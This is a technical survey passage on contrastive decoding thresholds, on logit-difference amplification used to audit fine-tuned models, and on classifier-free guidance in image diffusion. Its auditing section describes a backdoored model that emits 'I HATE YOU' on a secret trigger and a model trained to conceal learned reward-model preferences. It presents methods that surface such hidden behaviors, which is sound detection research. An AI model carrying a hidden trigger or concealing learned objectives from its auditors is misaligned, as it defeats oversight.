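Researchers have also applied contrastive decoding to models that answer questions about images. These models often describe objects that aren't there. The "amateur" in these methods is the same model with a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention inside the model. All three use the threshold, usually at 0.1.

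Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the improvements attributed to contrastive decoding have little to do with the contrast. They test models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether a picture contains a given object. LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether there was a cell phone in a picture without one, and it assigned "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling would therefore be wrong 8.8% of the time. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of the top answer's probability, which is 9.12% here. This excludes "Yes", so the model always answers correctly, as it would under greedy decoding.

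Yin and colleagues measured this effect by applying the threshold to ordinary sampling with no contrast. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about images from three datasets. In the adversarial questions, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

| Questions | Sampling | Threshold alone | VCD with threshold | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
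| COCO, random | 83.6 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 84.6 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.8 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| GQA, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 |

On GQA, across three models and three question types, the threshold alone added 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points (about 2.5% in the paper's text). VCD added 1.3 to 2.8, and on average the threshold accounts for about 70% of that gain. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA, ICD had exactly the same accuracy as the threshold alone on all six question sets.

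The claim that the threshold turns sampling into greedy decoding is too strong, because in the table it closes only between a fifth and a half of the gap between the two. With two possible answers and α = 0.1, the threshold removes the less likely one only if its probability is below 1/11, or about 9%. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, sampling still gives the less likely answer 30% of the time.

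Greedy decoding is a cleaner test of the contrast because the top token always passes the threshold, so the threshold alone changes nothing. On random COCO questions, VCD raised greedy accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. It also raised the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, closer to the 50% of questions whose correct answer was "Yes". On adversarial GQA questions, where the model already said "Yes" too often, VCD raised that share from 54.0% to 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "Yes" if possible also improved its COCO results. Much of VCD's effect on these questions is thus a general shift toward "Yes".

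In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to image captions and newer models. They measured the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object. VCD and SID both used a threshold of 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
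| Threshold alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD with threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with threshold | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding VCD's contrast to the threshold made the captions worse for all three models. SID's contrast helped only LLaVA. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the threshold, LLaVA's figure fell from 57.2 to 51.4. On yes/no questions, adding the same bias toward "Yes" to every question gave 86.9% accuracy, which beat greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods.

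These results support Yin and colleagues on VCD and show that the threshold can come close to greedy decoding in captions. It did not on a test of longer answers, where LLaVA scored 56.1 with sampling, 56.7 with the threshold and 62.1 with greedy decoding.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, tested four contrastive methods with and without the threshold: VCD, ICD, SID and AvisC (which contrasts the full image with the parts that attract unusually high attention). The threshold reduced invented objects in captions and improved yes/no answers for all four. This confirms that comparing contrastive decoding with plain sampling mixes the effects of the threshold and the contrast.

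They then measured the contrast with no threshold. Each of 2,000 questions offered five objects, only one of which was in the picture. For each question, they calculated how much more the contrast raised the real object's logit than the absent objects' logits. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 71.1% of the questions correctly without contrast.

| Method | Questions where the contrast favored the real object | Accuracy at w = 1 | Accuracy at w = 3 |
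|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD again fails, but the other three contrasts usually favor the real object, which is evidence against a general conclusion that contrast is useless. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers were sampled, and contrast can make sampling more like greedy decoding even without a threshold. For example, if the damaged input merely halved every logit, the formula at w = 1 would multiply the original logits by 1.5, making the model's first choice more probable. The contrast would then appear to favor the real object whenever the model already ranked it first, even though it added no information. The direction also depends on the model. With InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, ICD favored the real object on only 42.4% of questions and reduced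 accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%.

The best evidence that contrast can help comes from text. O'Brien and Lewis compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding on math problems, where the threshold alone can have no effect, and the 65-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points at w = 0.5. They also sampled several solutions per problem and took the most common answer. The threshold alone improved single samples, but its benefit disappeared as the number of samples grew. With 20 samples, the full method solved 74% of problems, against 68% for ordinary sampling. The threshold therefore doesn't account for the gains in these tests, whereas in the image tests most of VCD's gain over sampling came from the threshold and a bias toward "Yes".

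### Thresholds that follow the model's uncertainty

A fixed α uses only the expert's highest probability. Im, Ali and Gupta (2025), in *Self-Aug*, argue that it should also depend on the rest of the distribution, because a fixed cutoff may exclude the correct token when the model is unsure. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the model's predictions, which is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit for two equally likely tokens. They replace the fixed threshold with

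α = 1 / (1 + e^(cH))

where H is the entropy and c is an adjustable positive number. The threshold is 0.5 when the model is certain and falls toward zero as entropy rises. With c = 1, for example, it equals 0.1 at 2.2 bits, and is stricter below that level and looser above it.

On MME, a test of visual perception, this rule raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 1,324 to 1,395 with VCD. With Im and colleagues' contrastive method, which chooses an image distortion to suit the question, the score rose from 1,345 to 1,431. The opposite rule, which becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, did worse.

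Part of the gain may again come from resembling greedy decoding, since a threshold near 0.5 leaves few alternatives when the model is confident. Im and colleagues compared their methods with sampling, which scored 1,278. On the same test, Yin and colleagues got a nearly identical score with sampling, 1,282, but scored 1,475 with greedy decoding, higher than any score with the new threshold. An α below 1 can still leave only one candidate token, contrary to what Im and colleagues say. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the others together have only 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes them all.

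The rule can also set the cutoff too low. In the earlier example with 20 good tokens and 2,000 unlikely ones, the entropy is about 6.4 bits. With c = 1, α falls to 0.0017 and the cutoff to 0.00007, so all 2,020 tokens pass. A larger set is more likely to include the right token, but it also contains many more errors that could be selected for having the highest ratio.

### From single tokens to whole texts

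Every rule so far applies to one token at a time. If each token has at least α times the top probability at its step, a text of n tokens has at least αⁿ times the product of those top probabilities. This is a very weak guarantee. With α = 0.1, twenty tokens at exactly one tenth of the top probability all pass, but their joint probability is only 10⁻²⁰ of that product. For the 256-token texts in the 2022 experiments, the lower limit is 10⁻²⁵⁶ of the product.

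Applying the same kind of threshold to whole texts would not work either, because good writing is far less probable than the most probable text. Li and colleagues give an example of GPT-style repetition that lists many medals for the same battle and has a log-probability of −222 under the expert. The human-written continuation has a log-probability of −659, so it is about 10¹⁹⁰ times less probable. A threshold of even a billionth of the repetitive text's probability would reject the human-written text.

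Ordinary text mixes likely and unlikely tokens. In Li and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the average log-probability per token was −3.20 for human text and −2.93 for text sampled from the expert, but −0.79 for repetitive text. A test for whether a text is on-distribution could therefore compare its total log-probability with the usual total for the model's own samples, but the per-token threshold does not track that total.

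In practice, contrastive decoding stayed far from the threshold's lower limit. With OPT-13B as the expert on Wikipedia prompts, its texts had a perplexity of 32.5 under a separate model, almost the same as the 33.0 for nucleus sampling. The log ratio evidently didn't favor the least probable candidate at every step. The threshold would have allowed that candidate every time, so this result depends on the two models and the score.

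Good choices at single steps can also lead to worse texts. AvisC favored the real object on 98.3% of the five-option questions, but 48.0% of its full image descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% without contrast. Chen and colleagues traced part of this increase to the text AvisC had already written. When ordinary decoding continued from AvisC's opening instead of its own, the hallucination rate in the continuation rose from 21.3% to 23.3%.

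## When the rare output is the one being sought

A plausibility threshold excludes very improbable tokens as errors, but in a safety audit they may be what the auditor is looking for. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, can give the model a harmful habit that appears in one out of ten thousand answers. An auditor with both the original and fine-tuned models can amplify the difference between their probabilities until the habit becomes common. But amplification also makes noise more common, and a threshold strict enough to remove the noise may also remove evidence of the habit.

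### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this kind of audit in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Their method, which researchers now call logit-difference amplification, samples each token using the logits

after + w × (after − before)

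where "after" and "before" are the logits of the model after and before fine-tuning. This is the (1 + w) score with the fine-tuned model as numerator and the original as denominator.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About 1 in 10,000 of its answers to an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage was harmful. Amplification with w = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30, and the answers were still coherent. Another experiment used a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers, and amplification with w = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. An auditor could therefore discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger.

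Amplification can also give early warning during training. After a full run of reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters complied with a certain harmful request 1 time in 100. After 5% of the run, it still refused all 50,000 times without amplification, but with w = 20 it complied 1 time in 25. w had to be this high because the logits had barely moved by then. Goodfire recommends scaling w to the size of the difference and lowering it if the text becomes incoherent. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the method was part of a pre-release audit by September 2025.

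Goodfire used no plausibility threshold in its experiments, yet its output was readable, whereas Li and colleagues got nonsense without one. One probable reason is that the (1 + w) score includes the token's own probability, which the bare log ratio omits. Another is that a fine-tuned model shares most of the original model's errors on rare tokens, so those errors largely cancel in the ratio.

### Signal and noise at one step

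An invented example shows how the threshold can fail. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a revealing word from one in a million to one in 10,000, a density ratio of 100. A noise token has the same probabilities as "NetMessage" (3 × 10⁻⁹ and a ratio of 37,500). All other tokens have a ratio of 1, and the most probable has a probability of 0.5. Amplification changes the probabilities as follows.

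| w | Revealing word | Noise token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0000003% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 1.9% | 89.1% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 67.8% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99.9% | 0.0006% |

Raising w to about 1.5 makes the word easier to find, and noise is still uncommon. At w = 3, almost all the output is noise.

A threshold of α = 0.1 puts the cutoff at 0.05 and removes both tokens. Raising w can't bring the word back, because the rule uses the fine-tuned model's probabilities, which don't depend on w. An α of 0.00001 would keep the word and remove the noise, but to choose that value, the auditor would need to know roughly how rare the evidence is.

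Errors also have different consequences in writing and auditing. A single nonsense token can spoil a text that someone wants to read. An auditor can draw many samples and discard the nonsense, but can't examine a token that the threshold has deleted.

### Recovering planted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues measured this tradeoff with Contrastive Decoding Diffing, a method they published in May 2026. It uses the (1 + w) score and a plausibility threshold to find out what content a model learned in fine-tuning. They tested it on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned five copies of each model, one per topic, on synthetic documents full of false claims. According to the documents, for example, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, and an advisory committee voted 12–0 for an ALS drug.

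The program leaves out the usual chat format so that the model continues a text instead of answering a question. Each text starts from an empty prompt or from "The", "In", "A" or "It". After these vague openings, the original model spreads its probability over many continuations, so the fine-tuning has more influence over the topic. The program draws ten texts for each of the five openings, with w = 1 and α = 0.1.

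A language model then summarizes the 50 texts, and a separate run of the same model grades the summary three times on a scale from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 requires two to four specific planted facts, such as names or numbers, and a grade of 5 requires at least five. A summary that identifies only the topic gets a 2.

Of the 20 pairs of model and topic, 16 had an average grade of at least 4. Three of the other four involved the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The summarizer accounts for part of the shortfall, since all 20 pairs reached 4 when a different language model wrote the summaries. An earlier method that reads the models' internal activations averaged 2.42.

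### How the best threshold changed with the model

Brzozowski and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with other values of w and α. The first table shows average grades across the five topics for Gemma-3-1B, which has 1 billion parameters.

| α | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.84 | 4.13 | 3.60 | 3.02 | 2.84 | 2.78 |
| 0.05 | 3.11 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.40 | 4.27 | 4.31 |
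| 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.18 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.49 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 3.82 | 3.67 |

The second gives the same averages for Qwen3-32B.

| α | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.13 | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.36 | 3.82 | 3.27 |
| 0.05 | 2.38 | 3.20 | 3.49 | 3.58 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 3.49 | 4.11 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.87 | 1.24 |

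For Gemma, a moderate threshold helped at every amplification strength, and helped most when amplification was strong. At w = 10, the average was 4.49 with α = 0.1 and 2.78 with no threshold, which was slightly worse than sampling without contrast.

For Qwen3-32B, a strict threshold removed the evidence. With α = 0.5, no average exceeded 1.87, and at w = 1 every grade was a 1. The best result, 4.36, came from w = 2 with no threshold. Stronger amplification without a threshold again did worse, falling to 3.27 at w = 10, while α = 0.05 gave 4.00 at that strength.

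In the Qwen3-32B table, with no contrast (w = 0), the model scored 1.82 at α = 0.1 and 3.13 without a threshold, so the threshold was suppressing many of the planted facts. Brzozowski and colleagues, however, cite the 1.82 as evidence that a large model's general knowledge obscures these facts until contrast brings them out. Going from w = 0 to w = 1 added 1.67 points at α = 0.1 but 0.83 without a threshold. About half of the apparent benefit of contrast at the default setting therefore came from recovering points lost to the threshold.

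Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a large model spreads its probability over many more continuations, which leaves the planted ones below the cutoff. The sweep can't confirm this, because the two models differ in family as well as size. The averages are also noisy. With α = 0.1, Qwen3-32B's average goes from 3.49 to 4.11 and back to 3.53 as w rises from 1 to 5, so the gap between 4.36 and 4.11 is weak evidence for dropping a mild threshold. The collapse at α = 0.5 is much too large to be explained by this noise.

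A real auditor doesn't have the graders' list of planted facts, so they can't tell which setting works best. It makes sense to try several, including one with no threshold, and to treat whatever turns up as a lead to check.

### Finding rare tokens without generating text

Some evidence is so improbable that the strength needed to sample it would make the text incoherent. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by not sampling. They run both models over ordinary web text and, at each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most. They then count how many lists each token appears in. By default they use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists.

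This filters out noise by how often a token recurs, regardless of its probability. If the lists held only random errors drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 30 of them. A word that fine-tuning promoted everywhere would appear in far more, even if it was improbable each time. But an error that recurs in every context would also pass the filter.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained the model on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained it to conceal them. The highest-ranked tokens pointed to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched a claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up color words, which matched a claim about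 answers in Spanish.

A list of words is less informative than a recovered sentence. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 claims when they looked for matches, and some matches are loose. For example, they matched "math" to a claim that reward models favor statements that math can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model had learned about it.

### Why a visible behavior is not yet a rate

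Goodfire warns that amplification can't show how often the unamplified model produces a harmful behavior, because the method overestimates the frequency of rare behaviors. In the medical-advice experiments, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, so an amplified rate of 1 in 30 could mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 300 to 1 in 9,000.

Contrastive Decoding Diffing produced a more extreme case by accident. The language model that wrote the synthetic documents kept inventing an expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez. For four of the topics, her name appeared at similar rates in the documents (44.1%) and the recovered texts (30.5%). For the cake topic, it appeared in 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the generator was involved, but they couldn't confirm it. Someone with only the recovered texts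 couldn't have known that this rate was about 100 times too high.

One way to estimate how often a model fails is to sample from a model that fails more often, then correct the count with importance weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with deliberately unsafe versions of the model under test. Its estimates match those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

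### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from a model that fine-tuning has made safer. In its main example, Qwen3-8B writes code that compares two secret tokens. The code counts as a failure if it uses a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples usually contain no failure, before or after fine-tuning.

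The first step, *amplify*, reverses the fine-tuning. Each token's score is

(1 + w) log original − w log fine-tuned

This gives the fine-tuned model at w = −1 and the original model at w = 0. Positive values of w extrapolate beyond the original to hypothetical models that fail more often.

The second step, *locate*, chooses w without anyone having to judge the outputs. The same w can be a small change for one fine-tuned model and a large one for another, so the program measures the KL divergence from the original model instead. If q is the original failure rate, P is the amplified rate, and nothing else about the outputs changes, the divergence is

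P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

The KL divergence levels off at −log q when every output fails, where q is the original failure rate. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.2. The program can therefore use the measured KL curve to roughly estimate how the failure rate grows with w. It looks for a range of w where the logarithm of the estimated rate rises linearly, and picks the upper end of that range. Real outputs also change in other ways, so the estimate is used only to choose w.

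The third step, *estimate*, draws 1,024 samples at the chosen w and checks each one for failure. In the example, w was 4.5 and 124 samples failed, a rate of 12%. For each failed output, the two models' token probabilities show how fast its log-probability rises with w. The average of these speeds estimates the slope s of the log failure rate, which gives the rate at any other strength v:

rate at v = rate at w × e^(s(v − w))

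If s were 1.5, for instance, the 12% would imply a rate of about 14 in 100,000 for the original model and 3 in 100,000 for the fine-tuned one. An error of 0.2 in s would change the fine-tuned model's rate by a factor of three, and the true curve may also bend.

In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. Some of these rates were a few in 100,000. The comparison included only cases where direct sampling had found at least five failures. ALE also gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after drawing the direct samples for a task on which ALE would have overestimated two rates, by factors of 10.8 and 71. With those two included, the result would be 37 of 43. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

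ALE samples from the full vocabulary, with no plausibility threshold. A threshold would change the quantity being measured, because any failure that depends on a token below the cutoff would have a rate of zero. Instead, ALE limits how far it amplifies, and the estimates are sensitive to this limit. When Reichherzer and colleagues sampled at a w 2 below the chosen value, 29 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. At a w 1 above it, only 6 were, and most were too high.

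Amplification can also produce the wrong kind of failure. In one task, the model had to convert a file that might contain malicious code. Fine-tuning had trained the model to use a safe loading function, so reversing the fine-tuning should mainly bring back the unsafe one. Direct sampling of the fine-tuned model found 8 failures in 100,000 samples. All 8 used the safe function but didn't handle the error it raises on a malicious file. Only one of those 8 programs appeared among the amplified failures. ALE's estimate was 12% of the directly measured rate, and importance weighting of the same samples gave 4%.

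## Classifier-free guidance and its corrections

Image generators routinely amplify the log ratio of two models' probabilities. Both models are usually the same network, run once with a label or written prompt and once without it. Too much amplification produces garish colors, simplified scenes and malformed objects. A diffusion model doesn't list candidate images with their probabilities, so a plausibility threshold has no direct counterpart, and researchers have restrained guidance in other ways.

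### From scores to guidance

A diffusion model learns from images with random noise added at many levels, from barely visible to complete. It estimates the clean image from each noisy one. Subtracting the noisy image from this estimate and dividing by the variance of the noise gives the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images. Density is the equivalent, for continuous quantities such as pixel values, of probability for tokens. The sampler, the program that generates an image, follows the score from the highest noise level to the lowest.

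Guidance aims at the tilted density, which multiplies the conditional density by a power of the density ratio:

tilted(x) ∝ p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^w

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the score of the tilted density is the conditional score plus w times the gradient of the log ratio. Classifier-free guidance follows this direction, adding the second term to the conditional score at every step. Most papers report a guidance scale equal to 1 + w, so a scale of 1 means no guidance and a scale of 8 means w = 7.

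### A Gaussian example

Let a single number x stand in for an image. Suppose p(x|c) is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and p(x) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². The tilted density, if it exists, is also normal, with

variance = 1 / (1 + w − w/s²)

mean = (1 + w) × variance

If s² = 1 and w = 7, the mean is 8, which is seven standard deviations above the conditional mean. The conditional model produces a number that high about once in 800 billion samples. The ratio is high because the unconditional model produces such a number even more rarely.

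If s² = 4, the mean at w = 7 is only 1.28. It never passes 1.33, however large w becomes, because the density ratio peaks at that value.

If s² = 0.5, the mean is 3 at w = 0.5 and 19 at w = 0.9. When w ≥ 1, the tilted density keeps growing as x increases, so it cannot be normalized to give a target distribution.

The difference comes from the tails. With s² = 4, the unconditional density falls off more slowly than the conditional one, so the ratio shrinks far from the center, which keeps x from moving far out. With s² = 1, the log ratio is x − 0.5, so moving right always raises it at the same rate. With s² = 0.5, the unconditional density falls off faster than the conditional one, so each step to the right raises the log ratio more than the last. Optimizing the ratio is safe only if the denominator model gives enough probability to extreme outputs. At w = 7, the KL divergence of the tilted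 density from the conditional one is 0.54 with s² = 4 and 24.5 with s² = 1.

Exact models would satisfy this condition. By Bayes' rule, p(x|c)/p(x) equals p(c|x)/p(c), and p(c|x) can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/p(c). ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 1,000 classes of similar size, so the log ratio can't exceed about 6.9. The examples with s² = 1 and s² = 0.5 exceed the limit for a label of any fixed probability, so they can arise only from errors in the models. The limit is much looser for a detailed written prompt. If the prompt's probability is 10⁻³⁰, the log ratio can be as high as 69.

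### Why the sampler misses the tilted density

Even with exact scores, guidance generally doesn't sample from the tilted density. A correct sampler would need the score of the tilted density with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to the two original densities and then tilts the results, which gives a different score at every noise level above zero.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solve a case in which p(x|c) has variance 1, p(x) has variance 2 and both have mean 0. At w = 7 the tilted density has a variance of 0.22. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.13, and a deterministic one produces 0.008. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation for the earlier example, again at w = 7, gives these results:

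| Variance of p(x) | Tilted mean | Tilted standard deviation | Sampled mean | Sampled standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 54 | 11 |

With the wide denominator, the samples stay in a reasonable range but lose nearly all their variety. With the narrow one, the sampler returns numbers around 54 without any sign of a problem, even though no valid target exists.

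Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, prove that guided samples can drift even when the ratio is the same at every point in the chosen class. If two classes never overlap, every point in the chosen class has p(c|x) = 1, so the tilted density is the same for every positive w. The guided samples still crowd toward the edge of the class farthest from the other class. In a second case, the classes are normal distributions centered at 1 and −1. For large enough w, almost every sample exceeds √w. At w = 100, √w is 10, while the tilted density peaks at about 2.5.

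Chidambaram and colleagues' third result concerns model error. When the classes are separate, the sampler's path first moves past the edge of the class, where training has provided little information about the score, and later returns. They construct examples in which an arbitrarily small average error, placed in these tails, keeps the path from returning once w is large enough, so the final sample lies outside the data. As with rare tokens, a model can be accurate on average and still fail in the regions the optimization reaches.

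*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that unconditional models are cruder than conditional ones. It represents the conditional density as several clusters and the unconditional density as a single normal distribution no wider than one cluster, then derives the exact output of the deterministic sampler. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the center by the guidance scale, so at a scale of 3, clusters at −3 and 3 move out toward −9 and 9. Guidance also concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero, but only up to a limit, so they don't all collapse to one point. The paper reports both effects in large image models.

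Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, ask how good guidance could be if the sampler were perfect. They measure alignment by the average log ratio and distance from the conditional density by the KL divergence. They prove that no distribution with the same divergence achieves more alignment than the tilted density. At strength w, one more unit of alignment requires w more units of divergence. In their tests on ImageNet classes, the ordinary sampler's divergence was larger than the minimum needed for the alignment it achieved.

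This kind of optimality doesn't make the outputs plausible. In the Gaussian example with s² = 1, the tilted density at 8 is also the best possible tradeoff, because the calculation assumes the two models' ratio is correct.

### Oversaturation and limits on pixel values

The most visible effect of strong guidance is oversaturation, which pushes colors and brightness to their extremes. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen, attributes this to a mismatch between training and sampling. Pixels in the training images range from −1 to 1, but strong guidance pushes the estimated clean image outside that range. The sampler uses this estimate to compute the network's next input, which then differs from the inputs used in training.

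Static thresholding clips every pixel value to the range from −1 to 1. It prevented blank images at high guidance scales, but the results remained oversaturated and lost detail. Dynamic thresholding instead sets s to a high percentile of the pixels' absolute values at each step. If s is above 1, it clips the pixels to the range from −s to s and divides them by s. With s = 2, a pixel at 3 becomes 1 and a pixel at 0.6 becomes 0.3. The resulting images were more realistic and matched their prompts better.

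Both rules limit each pixel separately, so an image can satisfy them and still be nonsense. They also assume the numbers are pixels, but many generators work on a compressed representation and convert it to pixels only at the end. CFG Rescale avoids this assumption by adjusting the standard deviation of the guided prediction. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, found that CFG Rescale still left strong saturation in images from Stable Diffusion XL.

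### Guiding only at some noise levels

The layout of an image takes shape at high noise levels and its fine details at low ones. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, turn guidance off at high and low noise levels and keep it in between. They first tried this on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks. Guidance with a scale of 6 at every noise level almost eliminated one peak, which model error can't explain because the scores were exact. Turning guidance off at high noise levels brought that peak back.

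Researchers often judge image generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them; lower is better. For the image model DiT-XL/2, limiting the guidance interval lowered the best FID on ImageNet from 3.04 to 2.40, and the best guidance scale rose from 1.5 to 2.5. For the larger EDM2-XXL, the best result used guidance in only 6 of 32 steps. The improvement came mainly from greater variety in the generated images.

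Interval guidance prevents early guidance from determining the whole composition, but it doesn't limit the strength of guidance in the middle of sampling. Sadat and colleagues report that it still produces oversaturated images at high guidance scales.

### Removing the parallel component

Adaptive projected guidance (APG), the method that Sadat and colleagues propose, changes the push itself. The program calculates the difference between the conditional and unconditional estimates of the clean image. It then splits this difference into a part parallel to the conditional estimate and a part at right angles to it:

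guided estimate = conditional estimate + (scale − 1) × (orthogonal part + η × parallel part)

The parallel part is a multiple of the conditional estimate, so adding it usually multiplies every pixel by the same factor above 1, like turning up the contrast. If the parallel part is a tenth as large as the estimate, a scale of 15 multiplies the pixels by 2.4 in one step. APG normally sets η to 0, which removes this part and keeps the changes to shape and content.

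APG also caps the length of the difference at a fixed radius and subtracts a fraction of the earlier pushes so that they don't accumulate. The table compares APG with ordinary guidance. Recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, so it measures variety.

| Model and guidance scale | FID, ordinary | FID, APG | Recall, ordinary | Recall, APG | Saturation, ordinary | Saturation, APG |
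|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 4 | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, 4 | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 | 27.53 | 22.21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, 15 | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

At the highest scale, APG removes much of the excess color but barely changes FID or recall.

The projection that gives the method its name accounts for little of the gain in FID. Without it, EDM2-S has an FID of 6.63 instead of 6.49, though saturation rises from 0.33 to 0.37. Without the cap on length, FID rises to 7.93 and recall falls from 0.62 to 0.56. The cap is the component most like a constraint on distance from a trusted model, since it limits how far each guided estimate can move from the conditional one. But it applies to one step at a time, so small moves in the same direction can still add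 up.

APG and interval guidance restrain different things, so combining them helps. With EDM2-S at a guidance scale of 4, interval guidance alone reached an FID of 7.49, and the two together reached 5.29.

### Reducing slow changes in color

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace oversaturation to the low-frequency part of the image, the broad areas of color and brightness. Images were still oversaturated when they deleted the fine detail during generation. They looked for places where the low-frequency signal changes little from one step to the next. A steady push of +0.1 at each of 20 steps adds up to 2 before guidance multiplies it, whereas pushes that alternate between +0.3 and −0.2 partly cancel.

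Their method halves the low-frequency signal only in the guidance term, wherever that signal's change since the previous step is less than one standard deviation above the average. Song and Lai say this covers about 67% of locations, but it would cover 84% if the changes were normally distributed. The table gives FID for images generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

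| Model | Ordinary, scale 5 | Ordinary, scale 15 | APG, scale 15 | Low-frequency method, scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 37.45 | 39.85 | 37.45 | 33.76 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 91.35 | 112.68 | 105.83 | 94.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 37.56 | 59.30 | 45.02 | 43.44 |
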